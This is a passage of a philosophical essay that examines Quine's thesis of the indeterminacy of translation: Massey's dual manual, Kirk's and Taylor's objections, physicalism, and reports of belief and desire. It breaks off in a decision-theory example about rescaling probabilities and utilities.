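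The astronomer is invented, and his two quantities make the case symmetrical. Quine gave no example of his own and admitted that translation might go less well. Crediting a foreigner with B might give shorter and more direct translations than crediting him with A, in which case simplicity could guide the choice. Or both schemes might be so contorted that a sensible translator would decide he held some other theory, or no coherent one. Quine needs only the possibility that both would do about equally well, each moderately awkward in different places.

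If that can happen, Quine argues, the indeterminacy of translation goes beyond the underdetermination of physics. Anna and Ben agree about physics, since both have adopted A, but what the astronomer believes is still open. Quine doubted that the question whether the astronomer "really" believes A or B had any significance. Noam Chomsky disagreed, because he thought translation was underdetermined only in the way that every science is.

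The argument applies only as far as a reader thinks physics is underdetermined. Someone who thinks only the most speculative physics is underdetermined has to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine thought that even ordinary talk about ordinary bodies was underdetermined, so he thought its translation was indeterminate too. He called this way of extending the doctrine "pressing from above".

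### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

The philosopher Robert Kirk rejected the doctrine in his book *Translation Determined* (1986). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that the argument from above faces a dilemma. Quine says that a translator's scheme is justified, in substance, by the match between observation sentences. If he relies here on the argument from rabbits and rabbit parts, the argument from above is not the independent argument he promised. If he doesn't, he can get from the underdetermination of physics to his conclusion only by assuming the indeterminacy of translation itself, namely that the matches between observation sentences are all the facts about translation there are and that several translations fit them.

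The evidence at a trial may fit both guilt and innocence, and a juror may still firmly believe that the defendant did it. So evidence can leave open what someone ought to believe without leaving open what he does believe. Quine would answer that the juror's belief shows only in what he says and does, and that in radical translation we are still working out what he says. This is a fair answer, but it depends on Quine's view that only behaviour could make a translation right. He held that view before he brought physics into the argument, and a reader who rejects it has no reason to change her mind on learning that physical theories are underdetermined.

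Even after Kirk's dilemma, the underdetermination of physics has some role in the argument for indeterminacy. Someone might grant Quine that only behaviour counts and still expect the whole of a speaker's behaviour to single out one translation. Theories like A and B give a reason to doubt that. But a defender of Quine needs a better pair of theories than my example of the drifting sun to make the doubt strong, and it is hard to see where he would find one. Anna's and Ben's translations both fit the astronomer's observation sentences and every inference he draws, because anyone can turn A into B by adding five kilometres a second to every velocity. For the same reason, most physicists today would say that A and B are a single theory with a redundant notion of absolute rest, in which case Anna and Ben disagree about as much as the surveyors did over metres and feet. If the theories differed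 so deeply that no such rule connected them, the astronomer's reasoning might well fit one better than the other.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Quine later all but gave up the claim that theories which fit all possible observations can contradict each other. He counted two such theories as rivals if nobody could reduce one to the other term by term. A and B would not be rivals by that test. The most striking feature of the original argument was that the translator charged the foreigner with an error by crediting him with a different theory. The translator no longer does so if the foreigner's supposed theory is compatible with the translator's own.

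Quine recognised a second way to extend the doctrine, which he called pressing from below. It starts from words whose reference nothing settles and looks for a sentence in which the choice of reference changes the truth value. Gilbert Harman supplied an example from arithmetic, where mathematicians have identified the whole numbers with sets in more than one way. John von Neumann took each number to be the set of all smaller ones, so that 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Ernst Zermelo took each number after 0 to be the set whose only member is the number before it, so that 5 is {4}. All of ordinary arithmetic comes out the same on both schemes, but "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's and false on Zermelo's.

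The conflict over "3 is a member of 5" is real and concerns a whole sentence, but it matters little. As Harman recognised, the sentence is nonsense to people who haven't first decided to treat numbers as sets. Quine's favourite case from a living language produces no such conflict. A Japanese speaker who counts oxen puts a word called a classifier between the numeral and the noun. A grammarian can attach the classifier to the numeral, making a special numeral for counting animals, and translate the noun as "ox". Or she can attach it to the noun and translate the noun as "cattle", as in "five head of cattle". The noun's reference changes, but the whole phrase still means five oxen. Quine thought it plausible that some long sentence containing "gavagai" would go into materially different English depending on whether the word meant rabbits or rabbit stages, but he offered this as an aid to imagination,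 not a proof. Neither way of pressing the thesis produced the pair of rival manuals he wanted, so "conjecture", his later word for the thesis about whole sentences, was fair.

### Massey's dual manual

Gerald Massey built rival manuals for an artificial language that resembles a fragment of English, with words for "all", "some", "and", "or", "not", "necessarily" and "possibly", and with ways of asserting, denying, asking and ordering. The ordinary manual pairs each sentence with itself. Jackman (2000), in *Indeterminacy and Assertion*, quotes Massey's rules for a second one, the dual manual. It exchanges "and" with "or", "all" with "some", "necessarily" with "possibly" and "yes" with "no". It keeps "not" unchanged and replaces every predicate with its complement, so "rabbit" becomes "non-rabbit".

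Take "All rabbits are vegetarians". A logician would spell it out as "Everything is either not a rabbit or a vegetarian". Applying the rules one at a time gives:

1. "Everything" becomes "something", and "or" becomes "and": something is not a rabbit and is a vegetarian.
2. "Rabbit" becomes "non-rabbit": something is not a non-rabbit and is a vegetarian.
3. "Vegetarian" becomes "non-vegetarian": something is not a non-rabbit and is a non-vegetarian.

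Something that is not a non-rabbit is a rabbit, so the result is "Some rabbits are non-vegetarians". This is the contradictory of the original sentence, so exactly one of the two is true.

The rules turn every sentence into its contradictory, as one can check by working up from the simplest. "Flopsy is a rabbit" becomes "Flopsy is a non-rabbit". If the manual already gives the contradictories of P and Q, it turns "P and Q" into "not-P or not-Q", which is true exactly when "P and Q" is false. The same holds for "all" and "some", because "Everything is P" is false exactly when something is not P. "Not" needs no change, since the contradictory of "not-P" is "not-not-P".

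So far this is a terrible manual, because it makes the speakers wrong about nearly everything. Massey rescues it by changing the speech act, so that what counts as an assertion in the ordinary manual counts as a denial in the dual manual.

| What the speaker says | By the ordinary manual | By the dual manual |
|---|---|---|
| "All rabbits are vegetarians" | He asserts that all rabbits are vegetarians | He denies that some rabbits are non-vegetarians |
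| "Flopsy is a rabbit" | He asserts that Flopsy is a rabbit | He denies that Flopsy is a non-rabbit |
| "So Flopsy is a vegetarian" | He asserts that Flopsy is a vegetarian | He denies that Flopsy is a non-vegetarian |
| "Yes", when asked whether Flopsy is a rabbit | He says yes to "Is Flopsy a rabbit?" | He says no to "Is Flopsy a non-rabbit?" |

The speaker's reasoning is as good in the last column as in the middle one. If no rabbit is a non-vegetarian and Flopsy is not a non-rabbit, then Flopsy is not a non-vegetarian. His answers also still fit the passing rabbits, because the change in every sentence and the change from assertion to denial cancel exactly.

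Massey claimed that Quine had overlooked force, which is whether a speaker is asserting a sentence, denying it, asking it and so on. What a speaker means depends on both the sentence and its force, so a linguist has to work out both. Quine half concedes this in a footnote to the 1970 article, where he says that even the translation of "Gavagai" presupposes a small analytical hypothesis, the decision about what to count as a sign of assent. The dual manual makes the opposite decision and carries it through the entire language.

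Massey also thought that such inversions happen. John Searle had a friend who went through life believing that "hoi polloi" meant the elite and that English speakers generally used the phrase ironically, so nobody noticed his mistake. The Walbiri of central Australia (now usually spelled Warlpiri) had a ceremonial language called "Upside-Down Walbiri", which men spoke to boys during initiation. According to Massey, it results from replacing Walbiri expressions with their opposites.

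Jackman argues that neither case works. A man who thinks he is being ironic behaves differently from a literal speaker, because when challenged he protests that he has been misunderstood instead of defending the remark. Jackman also checked the 1971 article by Kenneth Hale that Massey cites on the Walbiri, and found no evidence that men exchanged "and" with "or" or assertion with denial. The opposites were things like kangaroo and euro (another large marsupial), or two kinds of eucalyptus. One guardian spoke the upside-down language while another interpreted in ordinary Walbiri, which made it much easier to learn. Jackman adds that the language could not have worked like the dual manual, because a fully dualised Walbiri would sound exactly like Walbiri and there would be no point in having it.

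### Are the dual manual and the ordinary one rivals?

Kirk attacked Massey's translation manuals in *On three alleged rivals to homophonic translation* (1982), and Massey replied in the same volume of *Philosophical Studies* with *Bizarre translation defended* (1982). In his 1986 book, Kirk still argued that the manuals are empirically inadequate, meaning that they don't fit what speakers are disposed to do. Hitchcock defended the manuals against Kirk's objections in *Massey and Kirk on the Indeterminacy of Translation* (1992).

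Three years later, in *Permutation or Translation* (1995), Hitchcock suggested that the quarrel had a deeper source. He used the dispute between Massey and Kirk to argue that the second chapter of *Word and Object* contains two very different formulations of the indeterminacy thesis. Quine does put the thesis in two ways there. One is that the sentences of a language could be mapped onto one another so that a speaker's dispositions to speak stayed the same overall, though the mapping didn't pair sentences with their equivalents. The other is the familiar version about conflicting translation manuals.

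Massey's example fails on the version of the thesis that requires a speaker's dispositions to stay unchanged, but it may work on the version about translation manuals. The example exchanges every sentence with its contradictory, and "yes" with "no". This preserves the speaker's dispositions to answer questions. He is disposed to say yes to "Is Flopsy a rabbit?", and the exchange turns this into a disposition to say no to "Is Flopsy a non-rabbit?", which he also has. But the exchange doesn't preserve his dispositions to make unprompted remarks. When a rabbit runs past, he is disposed to call out "A rabbit!", and the exchange turns this into a disposition to call out "A non-rabbit!", which he doesn't have. A linguist with a translation manual can avoid this problem by describing the shout of "A rabbit!" as a denial that there is a non-rabbit there. So Massey has an instance of the thesis about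 manuals only if a speaker who constantly volunteers denials is a genuine alternative to one who makes assertions.

*Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* gives a reason to be suspicious of Massey's manuals. Suppose a program translated German into English as well as the best human translator, except that it put "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would still be very valuable, since a secretary could delete the extra words. Each English sentence would be the negation of what the German sentence means, yet the output would obviously be an excellent translation with a quirk. The paper concludes that admitting Massey's manuals as correct would make Quine's thesis trivial.

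Jackman goes further in his reply, using chess to argue that the two manuals do not describe different speakers. Two players are each plainly trying to checkmate the other. On the ordinary description, the player who gives checkmate wins, and both are trying to win. On the reversed description, they are playing anti-chess, in which the player who is checkmated wins, and both are trying to lose. The reversed description also fits every move. If the players say they want to win, the person giving the reversed description takes their word "win" to mean "lose".

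Jackman thinks that winning is not something in its own right, which people could either seek or avoid. The reversed game seems possible only if one supposes that it is. One can teach a child chess by telling her to try to checkmate her opponent, baseball by telling her to score more runs, and hearts by telling her to score fewer points, all without using the word "win". A people with many games might have no such word. If they introduced one, it would be shorthand for whatever the players of each game are trying to bring about. If travellers reported a country where everybody always tried to do what was called "losing", it would be sensible to conclude that "losing" was the local word for winning.

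Jackman thinks that assertion is to truth as competing is to winning. A strong player may try to lose to his boss, but he has to pretend to be trying to win, and the pretence works only because players generally do try to win. Someone who thinks we grasp truth and falsity before we learn that assertions aim at truth has to allow for a community whose utterances all aim at falsity. Massey's dual manual shows that this person could not say how such a community would differ from ours. Jackman takes that as a reason to explain truth in terms of assertion instead, though he grants that the argument alone is hardly enough to establish this approach. He agrees with Quine, whom Massey called incoherent on this point, that force is settled in a way that the translation of sentences is not.

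I find the chess comparison convincing about the manuals, whatever one concludes about truth. Suppose a believer in anti-chess tries to find some sign of the difference. The players look miserable when checkmated, so he has to say that misery is how these people look when they have got what they wanted from a game, or else that they wanted not to get it. The prize goes to whoever gives checkmate, so he has to call it a penalty. Every such adjustment removes one more place where the two descriptions could have come apart, until they differ only in which outcome carries the label "winning". (A similar reversal is possible for rewards, since an agent that pursues a goal well may act just like one that pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible.)

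Jackman mentions in passing that assent and dissent, the notions Quine's followers usually work with, seem to be on an equal footing in a way that assertion and denial are not. This fits the result above for unprompted remarks. A linguist who only asks yes-or-no questions will find a speaker's answers symmetrical, so Massey's reversal will seem possible to her. If she also listens to what people say without being asked, she will find that they volunteer the sentences they would assent to and hardly ever the ones they would dissent from. She can still call these remarks "denials", but she would then be using "denial" to mean assertion.

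The dual manual also lacks the feature that made the argument from physics interesting. Anna and Ben differ over whether the astronomer has made a mistake about the sun. Here, denying that some rabbits are non-vegetarians is right or wrong in exactly the same circumstances as asserting that all rabbits are vegetarians, so the linguist will find the speaker mistaken on the same occasions and about the same animals whichever manual she uses. Massey's pair is complete for its small language, but both manuals attribute the same commitments to the speaker. Nobody has written a pair of the kind Quine described, which would attribute different commitments.

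## What "no fact of the matter" means

Nobody has written two translation manuals that fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and do but attribute different beliefs to them. Even if Quine had such a pair, there might still be a fact about what the speakers believe that nobody can discover, like the date on a coin that has since melted. To rule this out, Quine needs a further premise about what facts there are.

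### Chomsky's objection and Quine's reply

Noam Chomsky objected to Quine's thesis in the late 1960s, arguing that every science goes beyond its data and that several theories fit any set of data, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. On his view, a linguist who picks one of several translation manuals is in the same position as a physicist who picks one of several theories, so she should treat her manual as a hypothesis that may well be true.

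Quine replied that Chomsky had "missed" the point about indeterminacy rather than dismissed it. He agreed that evidence underdetermines translation, as it does physics. But suppose physicists chose one of the theories that fit the evidence, however arbitrarily, and everything that theory counts as a fact were settled. According to Quine, even this "whole truth about nature" would leave open the choice between translation manuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes translation as doubly underdetermined, because the evidence leaves open the choice of physical theory, and the chosen theory leaves open the choice of manual.

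Chomsky could object that if these people mean rabbits by "gavagai", then that is part of the whole truth about nature, and anyone who knew the whole truth would know it. Quine's reply works only if the whole truth about nature can be complete without including anything about meanings. Richard Rorty in effect refused to grant this in 1972, when he defended the view that there are facts of the matter in both physics and translation.

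### Physicalism as a premise

Quine leaves meanings off the list because he is a physicalist, who holds that nothing happens in the world "without some redistribution of microphysical states". In the standard example, the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules fixes its temperature, so two gases with the same average energy must have the same temperature. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains that Quine's physicalism requires only that the true account of a subject be the one account compatible with the actual distribution of physical states. It doesn't require anyone to translate that account into claims about particles. Nobody could define inflation in terms of particles, but two worlds with every particle in the same place would have the same rate of inflation.

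The same paper points out that the premise excludes less than one might think. Quine means by physics whatever science identifies the fundamental states whose redistribution makes anything happen. If there were immaterial souls and they did things, physics would have to deal with them. So nobody will refute this physicalism by discovering something strange. But the more physics may contain, the harder it is to be sure that nothing in it decides between two manuals. Quine therefore needs a second premise, and the argument in full looks like this:

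1. Two conflicting manuals fit all the speakers' dispositions to behave.
2. No physical facts except those dispositions bear on which manual is right.
3. So the physical facts leave both manuals standing.
4. Where the physical facts leave two accounts standing, no fact decides between them.
5. So no fact decides between the manuals.

Step 1 is the conjecture for which Quine never produced an example. Step 2 is his behaviourism about language, and step 4 is physicalism. Several critics, including Michael Friedman in a 1975 paper on physicalism and translation, took the thesis as an attack on linguistics as a science and traced it to these two commitments.

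The dissertation *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003) concludes that "fact of the matter" is a physicalist notion, but that Quine's definitive arguments for indeterminacy come from his behaviourism. That fits the steps above, where physicalism gives the conclusion its meaning and behaviourism provides most of the support for it. Someone can accept physicalism and still reject Quine's conclusion by holding that brain states or the causal links between words and things also bear on meaning.

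George's reading of Quine supports the conclusion without relying on any claim about particles. A claim that one man is another's father is true or false whether or not anyone can find out. But if a claim about what "gavagai" refers to only proposes a pairing of words, then two pairings that work equally well leave nothing to find out, just as there is no question of which is true when two seating plans both keep feuding cousins apart.

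This makes the step from many manuals to no fact of the matter almost immediate, but it requires believing that translators do nothing more than the host does. That is easier to believe about single words than about whole sentences. When Anna says that the foreign astronomer thinks the sun is at rest, she seems to be describing him, and she would expect to be wrong if he thinks it moves.

### Two readings that Quine cannot use

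Taylor (2013), in *Essays on indeterminacy*, set out to explain precisely what Quine meant by "no fact of the matter". He argues that Quine cannot accept two readings the phrase might suggest: that sentences such as "'Gavagai' means rabbit" are neither true nor false, and that nothing exists for them to be about.

Quine applies the notions of truth and existence only within a theory that somebody holds. For him, to call a sentence true is just to affirm it. A linguist who adopts the rabbit manual affirms that "gavagai" refers to rabbits, so she calls that sentence true, just as she would a sentence of chemistry. She can't step outside all theories to check which of her true sentences correspond to something in the world. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine also defends a logic in which every clear sentence is true or false, because it is simple, so the idea that some are neither would not have appealed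 to him.

So the phrase applies to a choice between two accounts, not to a whole topic. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* corrects the claim, sometimes made, that Quine recognised no facts about what words refer to. If "gavagai" refers to rabbits, that is partly because of how people use it, and if they had used it for horses, it would not have referred to rabbits. But according to Quine, no fact settles whether it refers to rabbits *as opposed to* what it refers to on some rival scheme that fits equally well.

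### Taylor's two conditions

On Quine's official account, two theories are physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same arrangements of the physical world. As Taylor reads him, there is no fact of the matter between two theories exactly when they are physically equivalent.

That condition is stronger than it looks. Suppose a people have the word "gavagai" and another word, "plim", which they say between two pointing gestures. They use "plim" only when talking about gavagais, and they have other words for comparing stones and trees. As before, the rabbit manual takes "plim" to mean "is the same as", and the part manual takes it to mean "is part of the same rabbit as". In this tiny language, both manuals fit everything the speakers are disposed to do.

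Suppose these people had also applied "plim" to stones, saying yes when someone pointed twice at one stone. The rabbit manual would still have fitted, but under the part manual they would have been claiming that a stone is part of the same rabbit as itself. A translator could add a special clause for stones, but that would make a third manual.

So there are two conditions to keep apart:

- **Both fit.** The physical facts, as they actually are, leave both manuals standing.
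- **Physical equivalence.** However the physical facts had been, the manuals would have stood or fallen together.

The rabbit and part manuals meet the first condition and fail the second. Quine's official account therefore implies that there is a fact of the matter about which is correct. This is absurd, because nothing about these people as they are favours either manual.

Taylor objects that each of Quine's arguments, even if we grant all its premises, establishes only that both manuals fit what the speakers are disposed to do. None of the arguments establishes what would have been the case if the speakers had had different dispositions.

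One objection is that people who applied "plim" to stones would be speaking another language, whereas Quine was talking about rival manuals for the same one. Taylor replies that the manuals do translate the same language. The imaginary speakers are relevant only because Quine's definition covers other ways the physical world could have been. Anyone who thinks they are irrelevant already agrees that the definition is too strong.

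The obvious fix is to drop physical equivalence and say there is no fact of the matter when both manuals fit the actual physical facts. Taylor thinks this is closer to what people ordinarily mean by indeterminacy, and he notes that most commentators, including Friedman, have read Quine that way. This change preserves the indeterminacy thesis but abandons Quine's official definition.

Some pairs do meet the stronger condition. Massey's dual manual comes from the ordinary manual by fixed rules, so the two would have fitted or failed together whatever the speakers had been like. The proxy functions are a harder case. Taylor holds that they too show only that both schemes fit, but reinterpreting a language through such a function keeps every sentence's truth value, whatever the world is like. If a scheme fits or fails only through the truth values of whole sentences, no change in anybody's habits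 could have made one scheme fit and the other fail, which looks like physical equivalence.

The pairs of translation manuals that clearly meet the stronger condition thus never disagree about whether a speaker is right, so critics call them trivial. Quine wanted a pair in which the two manuals credit the same person with conflicting beliefs, but such a pair would probably meet only the weaker condition.

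Taylor raises a second difficulty, which the repair doesn't address. Quine uses the same formula, that there is no difference of fact without a physical difference, both to state his physicalism and to explain what he means by "fact", and it can't do both. If it defines "fact", then physicalism is true by definition and not a claim about the world. Somebody who believes in non-physical truths about meaning could no longer call them facts, but would have been given no reason to stop believing in them. If the formula is instead a substantive doctrine about facts, Quine still has to explain what a fact is. Taylor ends by suggesting that a few of these notions may have to be explained in terms of each other. He sees the irony, since "Two Dogmas" objected that the only definitions of "true by meaning" were circular.

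### If physics has rivals too

Quine's contrast between physics and translation is also harder to defend because his view of physics kept changing. In 1986 Roger Gibson, one of his most sympathetic readers, pointed out that Quine had taken two positions on a pair of complete physical theories that contradict each other but fit every possible observation. He had said that only one is true, and also that both are. The first position implies that something beyond all possible observation makes a theory true, which is awkward for an empiricist. The second implies that the theories are two descriptions of one world, so choosing between them is no more a matter of fact than choosing between two translation manuals.

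Quine's example of a deep difference between theories comes from Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere and bodies shrink uniformly as they move away from its centre. The same observations fit both, but the second theory needs the term "centre of space", which has no counterpart in the first. Quine credits Donald Davidson with a way to remove outright contradictions between theories, which is to find the theoretical term that a disputed sentence depends on and spell it differently in each theory. The two theories are then compatible, and each contains some words that are foreign to the other.

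Quine describes two attitudes that a physicist who holds one of these theories could take to the other. The sectarian attitude is to keep one's own theory and treat the alien terms as meaningless, and the ecumenical attitude is to call both theories true. He admits that he had vacillated, and by 1992 he thought that the issue came down "to a question of words". But on the same pages he reconciles rival translation manuals in the same way, by letting each define its own relation, translation₁ and translation₂. If splitting a word removes the conflict in both physics and translation, it can't show that there is a fact of the matter in physics but not in translation.

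Quine might still fall back on the sectarian attitude. A physicist affirms her own physics, and that physics leaves the choice between translation manuals open. But a translator can likewise adopt the rabbit manual, add it to her other beliefs, and say that the rival manual is false. Her enlarged theory then settles what "gavagai" refers to as firmly as it settles the charge of the electron. Quine can object only that adding the manual says nothing new about where any particle is, and this objection again assumes physicalism. So his contrast between translation and physics rests on the priority he gives to physical description, and the number of theories that fit the evidence doesn't support it. *The bifurcation of scientific theories and indeterminacy of translation* (1975) goes further and claims that the indeterminacy thesis is inconsistent with Quine's own realism.

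Poincaré's geometries also underlie the closest example anyone has produced of the two manuals Quine wanted. In 1971 Edwin Levy used measurement in deviant geometries to construct an artificial example of competing translations, which Quine called plausible. Nick Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, doubts that such examples carry over to a natural language. The geometers' words also appear in ordinary talk, and a rival manual would have to make sense of them there too.

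### How much indeterminacy?

In a 1995 paper, Bostrom treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree. He first explains why even a small amount would be a problem for the ordinary notion of meaning. Suppose two correct manuals translate a foreign sentence S into the English sentences E₁ and E₂, which differ in meaning. If a correct translation means the same as its original, then E₁ and E₂ both mean the same as S, and therefore the same as each other. The ordinary notion of sameness of meaning would then be contradictory.

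How serious the contradiction is depends on how much of the language it affects and how far people would have to revise their notion of meaning to remove it. It might affect a few sentences of speculative physics, ordinary statements about the past, or nearly everything. People might only need to admit that some expressions are ambiguous in unexpected ways, or they might have to do what Quine proposed and speak of meaning only relative to a translation manual. Bostrom thinks Quine's proposal would amount to replacing the notion of meaning with another one. When minor changes are enough, he would say that there was no real indeterminacy, only some confusion about the word "meaning".

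He also describes how the indeterminacy could arise. A language of a dozen sentences about what is in view allows no rival translation manual. As speakers add words, a second manual may eventually become coherent too. Nobody would notice, because translators go on extending the manual they already have.

Bostrom offers the opinion that the indeterminacy is "at worst of a modest degree" and confined mostly to abstract talk, but the evidence for this is thin. The lack of a serious rival manual hardly supports it, because Quine expected rival manuals to be hard to produce. The trouble translators have with "white" and "ear" when they try to make the rabbit-part manual work is better evidence. Each adjustment to a word has to suit every other sentence that uses the word, and common words occur in a great many sentences. Words that appear only in a few theoretical sentences are much easier to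 reinterpret.

### A test for any pair of rivals

Taylor's two conditions can be turned into a test for rival interpretations of anything, including what someone wants.

**Weaker form.** Hold the physical facts exactly as they are, including everything the person is disposed to do. Do both interpretations still fit?

**Stronger form.** Now let the physical facts vary in any way at all. Would the two interpretations always fit together or fail together?

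| Rivals | Do both fit the facts as they are? | Would they always stand or fall together? |
|---|---|---|
| The melted coin: 1987 or 1988 | No, it had one date | No |
| The woman's walk: she enjoys the park, or she dislikes traffic | No, she is already disposed either to use an underpass or to ignore it | No |
| "Gavagai" and "plim": rabbits or rabbit parts | Yes | No |
| Massey's ordinary and dual manuals | Yes | Yes |

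If the answer to the weaker question is no, the case is at most one of underdetermination, and anyone who can't decide between the rivals lacks information. If the answer is yes, then for a physicalist nothing decides between them. If the answer to the stronger question is also yes, there is reason to ask whether the rivals were ever two interpretations, as with the surveyors who quarrel over metres and feet.

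Nobody can apply the test by listing particles, so in practice people rely on a prior opinion about what sort of thing could make an interpretation right, and that opinion needs a defence. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* asks how Quine knows that two rival theories in biology differ over a fact while two translation manuals don't. It argues that any answer will bring back the distinction between sentences that are true by meaning and sentences that are true because of how the world is, which Quine spent much of his career attacking.

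Philosophers who reject Quine's physicalism would answer the test in different ways. Some hold that truths about meaning are basic and don't reduce to anything else. Taylor mentions Paul Boghossian, who took this view in 1989 against Saul Kripke's sceptical argument about meaning. Someone who holds it can agree that both manuals for "gavagai" and "plim" fit the physical facts and still say that these people mean rabbits. She would have to accept that another people, identical to them down to the last atom, might mean rabbit parts. No observer could tell the two peoples apart, so only the speakers themselves could know the difference.

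If she finds that hard to accept, she can say that truths about meaning depend on physical facts even though nobody can define meaning in physical terms. Two physically identical peoples would then mean the same thing. But her answer to the weaker question has now changed to "no", because the physical facts rule out one of the manuals, though nobody has yet explained how. She also no longer disagrees with Quine's physicalism, which doesn't require such definitions. She instead rejects step 2, his claim that only behaviour counts, and needs to explain which other physical facts matter.

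## Belief and desire: the same choices explained in different ways

Quine's thesis is about what sentences mean, but it also affects reports of what people want. We can recognise some desires without a translator, but a report of a desire usually contains a piece of language. When we say "He wants the rain to stop" or "She hopes that the sun is at rest", the words after the verb are ours, and the person we are describing may not know any of them. In section 45 of *Word and Object*, "The double standard", Quine argued that such reports are therefore only as settled as translation is.

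### Reports of what people believe and want

Quine begins with quotation. Someone who repeats a man's exact words reports a physical event, much as he might report a bird call. To report *that* the man complained about the harvest, he imagines himself in the man's state of mind and says what would then come naturally to him in his own language. Quine calls this "an essentially dramatic act". Such a report can be more or less faithful, but no strict rule says how far it may depart from the original, and the acceptable distance depends on why one is quoting. Reports of belief and desire are looser still, because there is usually no utterance to compare them with.

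Some attributions of belief are still firm. Quine takes "He believes there is a rabbit there" to mean, roughly, that the man would assent to some sentence that has the stimulus meaning for him that "There's a rabbit" has for us. This works for matters that people can check by looking, and Quine suspects it is partly why we are so confident about the others. It doesn't settle what single words refer to. If we say that a foreigner's word refers to rabbits when he is disposed to apply it to all and only the things he believes to be rabbits, we still have to know whether he believes them to be rabbits or rabbit parts, which is the original question.

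Quine connects this with a thesis of the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano, in Roderick Chisholm's version. According to the thesis, nobody can explain words such as "believe", "want" and "mean" without using other words of the same family. Quine agrees, and thinks the thesis is "of a piece" with the indeterminacy of translation. He concludes that a separate science of belief and desire would have no subject matter, although the thesis could also be taken to show that such a science is needed. He still expects people to talk about beliefs and desires in everyday life, so he adopts a double standard. He allows only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms in describing "the true and ultimate structure of reality", but tolerates talk of beliefs and desires for other purposes.

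According to *The intentionality of observation* (1973), the indeterminacy of translation extends to desires and motives because we learn them by finding out what a person's words mean and then asking him. If the evidence doesn't settle what his words mean, his answer is also open to more than one interpretation.

Kirk objected to Quine's claim that two translators with rival manuals could agree in all their dispositions to speak, except when translating. If their own language contains phrases like "He says that" and "He believes that", they will also disagree when speaking English. Anna, for example, will accept "He believes that the sun is at rest" as a report about the foreign astronomer, and Ben won't. Quine (1968), in *Replies*, granted the point and widened the exception to cover reports of speech and belief. He took Kirk to have cast doubt on whether those reports are determinate,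 not on the indeterminacy of translation. Simpson, in *Brentano y Quine*, observes that Quine and his opponents agree that if reports of belief are in good order, then translation is determinate. His opponents hold that the reports are in good order, while Quine denies that translation is determinate. Simpson finds this odd because Quine had elsewhere called some of these reports indispensable and had worked hard to make logical sense of them.

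Gilbert Harman, who defended Quine, argued that the indeterminacy of translation amounts to the claim that beliefs and desires are attitudes to sentences and not to propositions, and Quine endorsed this formulation. A proposition is supposed to be what a sentence shares with its correct translations, and it belongs to no particular language. If there were propositions behind the sentences, a correct translation would be one that expressed the same proposition, so translation would be determinate. Conversely, if translation were determinate, we could define propositions as classes of sentences that translate one another. Harman also treated beliefs as hypothetical states of the nervous system, and Quine agreed. For Quine, accepting a sentence is such a state, the disposition to assent to it.

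Harman's version of the claim about desire is milder, because the indeterminacy affects only the English sentence we use to report the desire. Suppose the foreign astronomer hopes that the sun's ruma will stay at zero. Anna reports that he hopes the sun will stay at rest, and Ben reports that he hopes it will go on drifting. On this account there is still a fact about which sentence of his own language the astronomer wants to be true, and about which state of his nervous system this desire consists in.

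### Animals, and rankings that survive translation

Quine noticed that people ascribe wishes even to creatures that cannot speak. With a mouse, for example, we imagine its state of mind and put into words what would seem natural to us in that state. He thought "The dog believes there is a rabbit there" could make good sense if we required only that the dog have some way of telling rabbits from other things, rather than that it assent to a sentence.

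The argument from translation doesn't apply to a dog, because a dog has no language to translate and so there is no translation manual. We can ask whether the dog wants the rabbit, the undetached rabbit parts or the present rabbit stage, and nothing the dog does will favour one answer. But the three answers describe a single state of the dog in different English words, so they don't show that its desires are less determinate than a speaker's. Its behaviour does settle many other things about what it wants. It leaves its biscuits to chase the rabbit and gives up the rabbit when its owner whistles, however we describe the rabbit.

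Human rankings are just as stable. Suppose a speaker of the gavagai language is offered three bowls and chooses gavagai stew over yams and yams over porridge. On the rabbit manual he prefers stewed rabbit to yams, and on the part manual he prefers a stew of what were once rabbit parts, but the order of the bowls is the same on both. A proxy function doesn't change the order either, because it reinterprets the word for "prefers" along with the names of the bowls. Someone can therefore serve him the meal he prefers without choosing between the manuals.

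This stability has a limit, because the thing in front of a person isn't always what he takes himself to be choosing. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Romeo drinks poison when he could have had a life with Juliet. He does so because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to that life. To describe his ranking correctly, we have to know how he saw his options, and if he spoke another language, we might have to translate his words to find out. This hardly matters when the options are bowls of stew in plain view. But Quine's thesis does apply to desires when a man gives his best goat to a god or votes for a doctrine, because most of what he takes himself to be choosing may depend on sentences far from anything observable.

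### The umbrella

Even when no translation is needed, a person's choices can fail to determine her beliefs and desires. Suppose the woman who walks home from her office speaks English, and her only choice is whether to take an umbrella. In decision theory, a state s is a way things might turn out, here rain or dry weather. She gives each state a probability p(s). The utility u(s,a) measures how good things are for her if she does act a and the state is s. If she maximises expected utility, she picks the act with the largest sum of p(s)u(s,a) over all states.

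In the first account, which I will call the even account, she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. She values getting home dry under an umbrella in the rain at 8, carrying an umbrella she doesn't need at 4, getting soaked at 0 and walking in dry weather with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 and leaving it is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she takes it.

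Now choose a positive number k(s) for each state, multiply its probability by k(s) and divide its utilities by k(s). The new probabilities no longer add up to 1, so divide them all by their total, K. In symbols:

- p′(s) = k(s)p(s)/K, where K is the sum of k(s)p(s) over all the states
- u′(s,a) = u(s,a)/k(s)

k(s) cancels in each term of the new sum, so each act's new expected utility is its old one divided by K. K is positive and the same for every act, so the ranking of the acts doesn't change.

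With k = 4 for rain and 1 for dry, the products are 2 and 0.5, so K is 2.5 and the chance of rain becomes 0.8. I call the result the gloomy account.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Even account: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Umbrella | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 5 |
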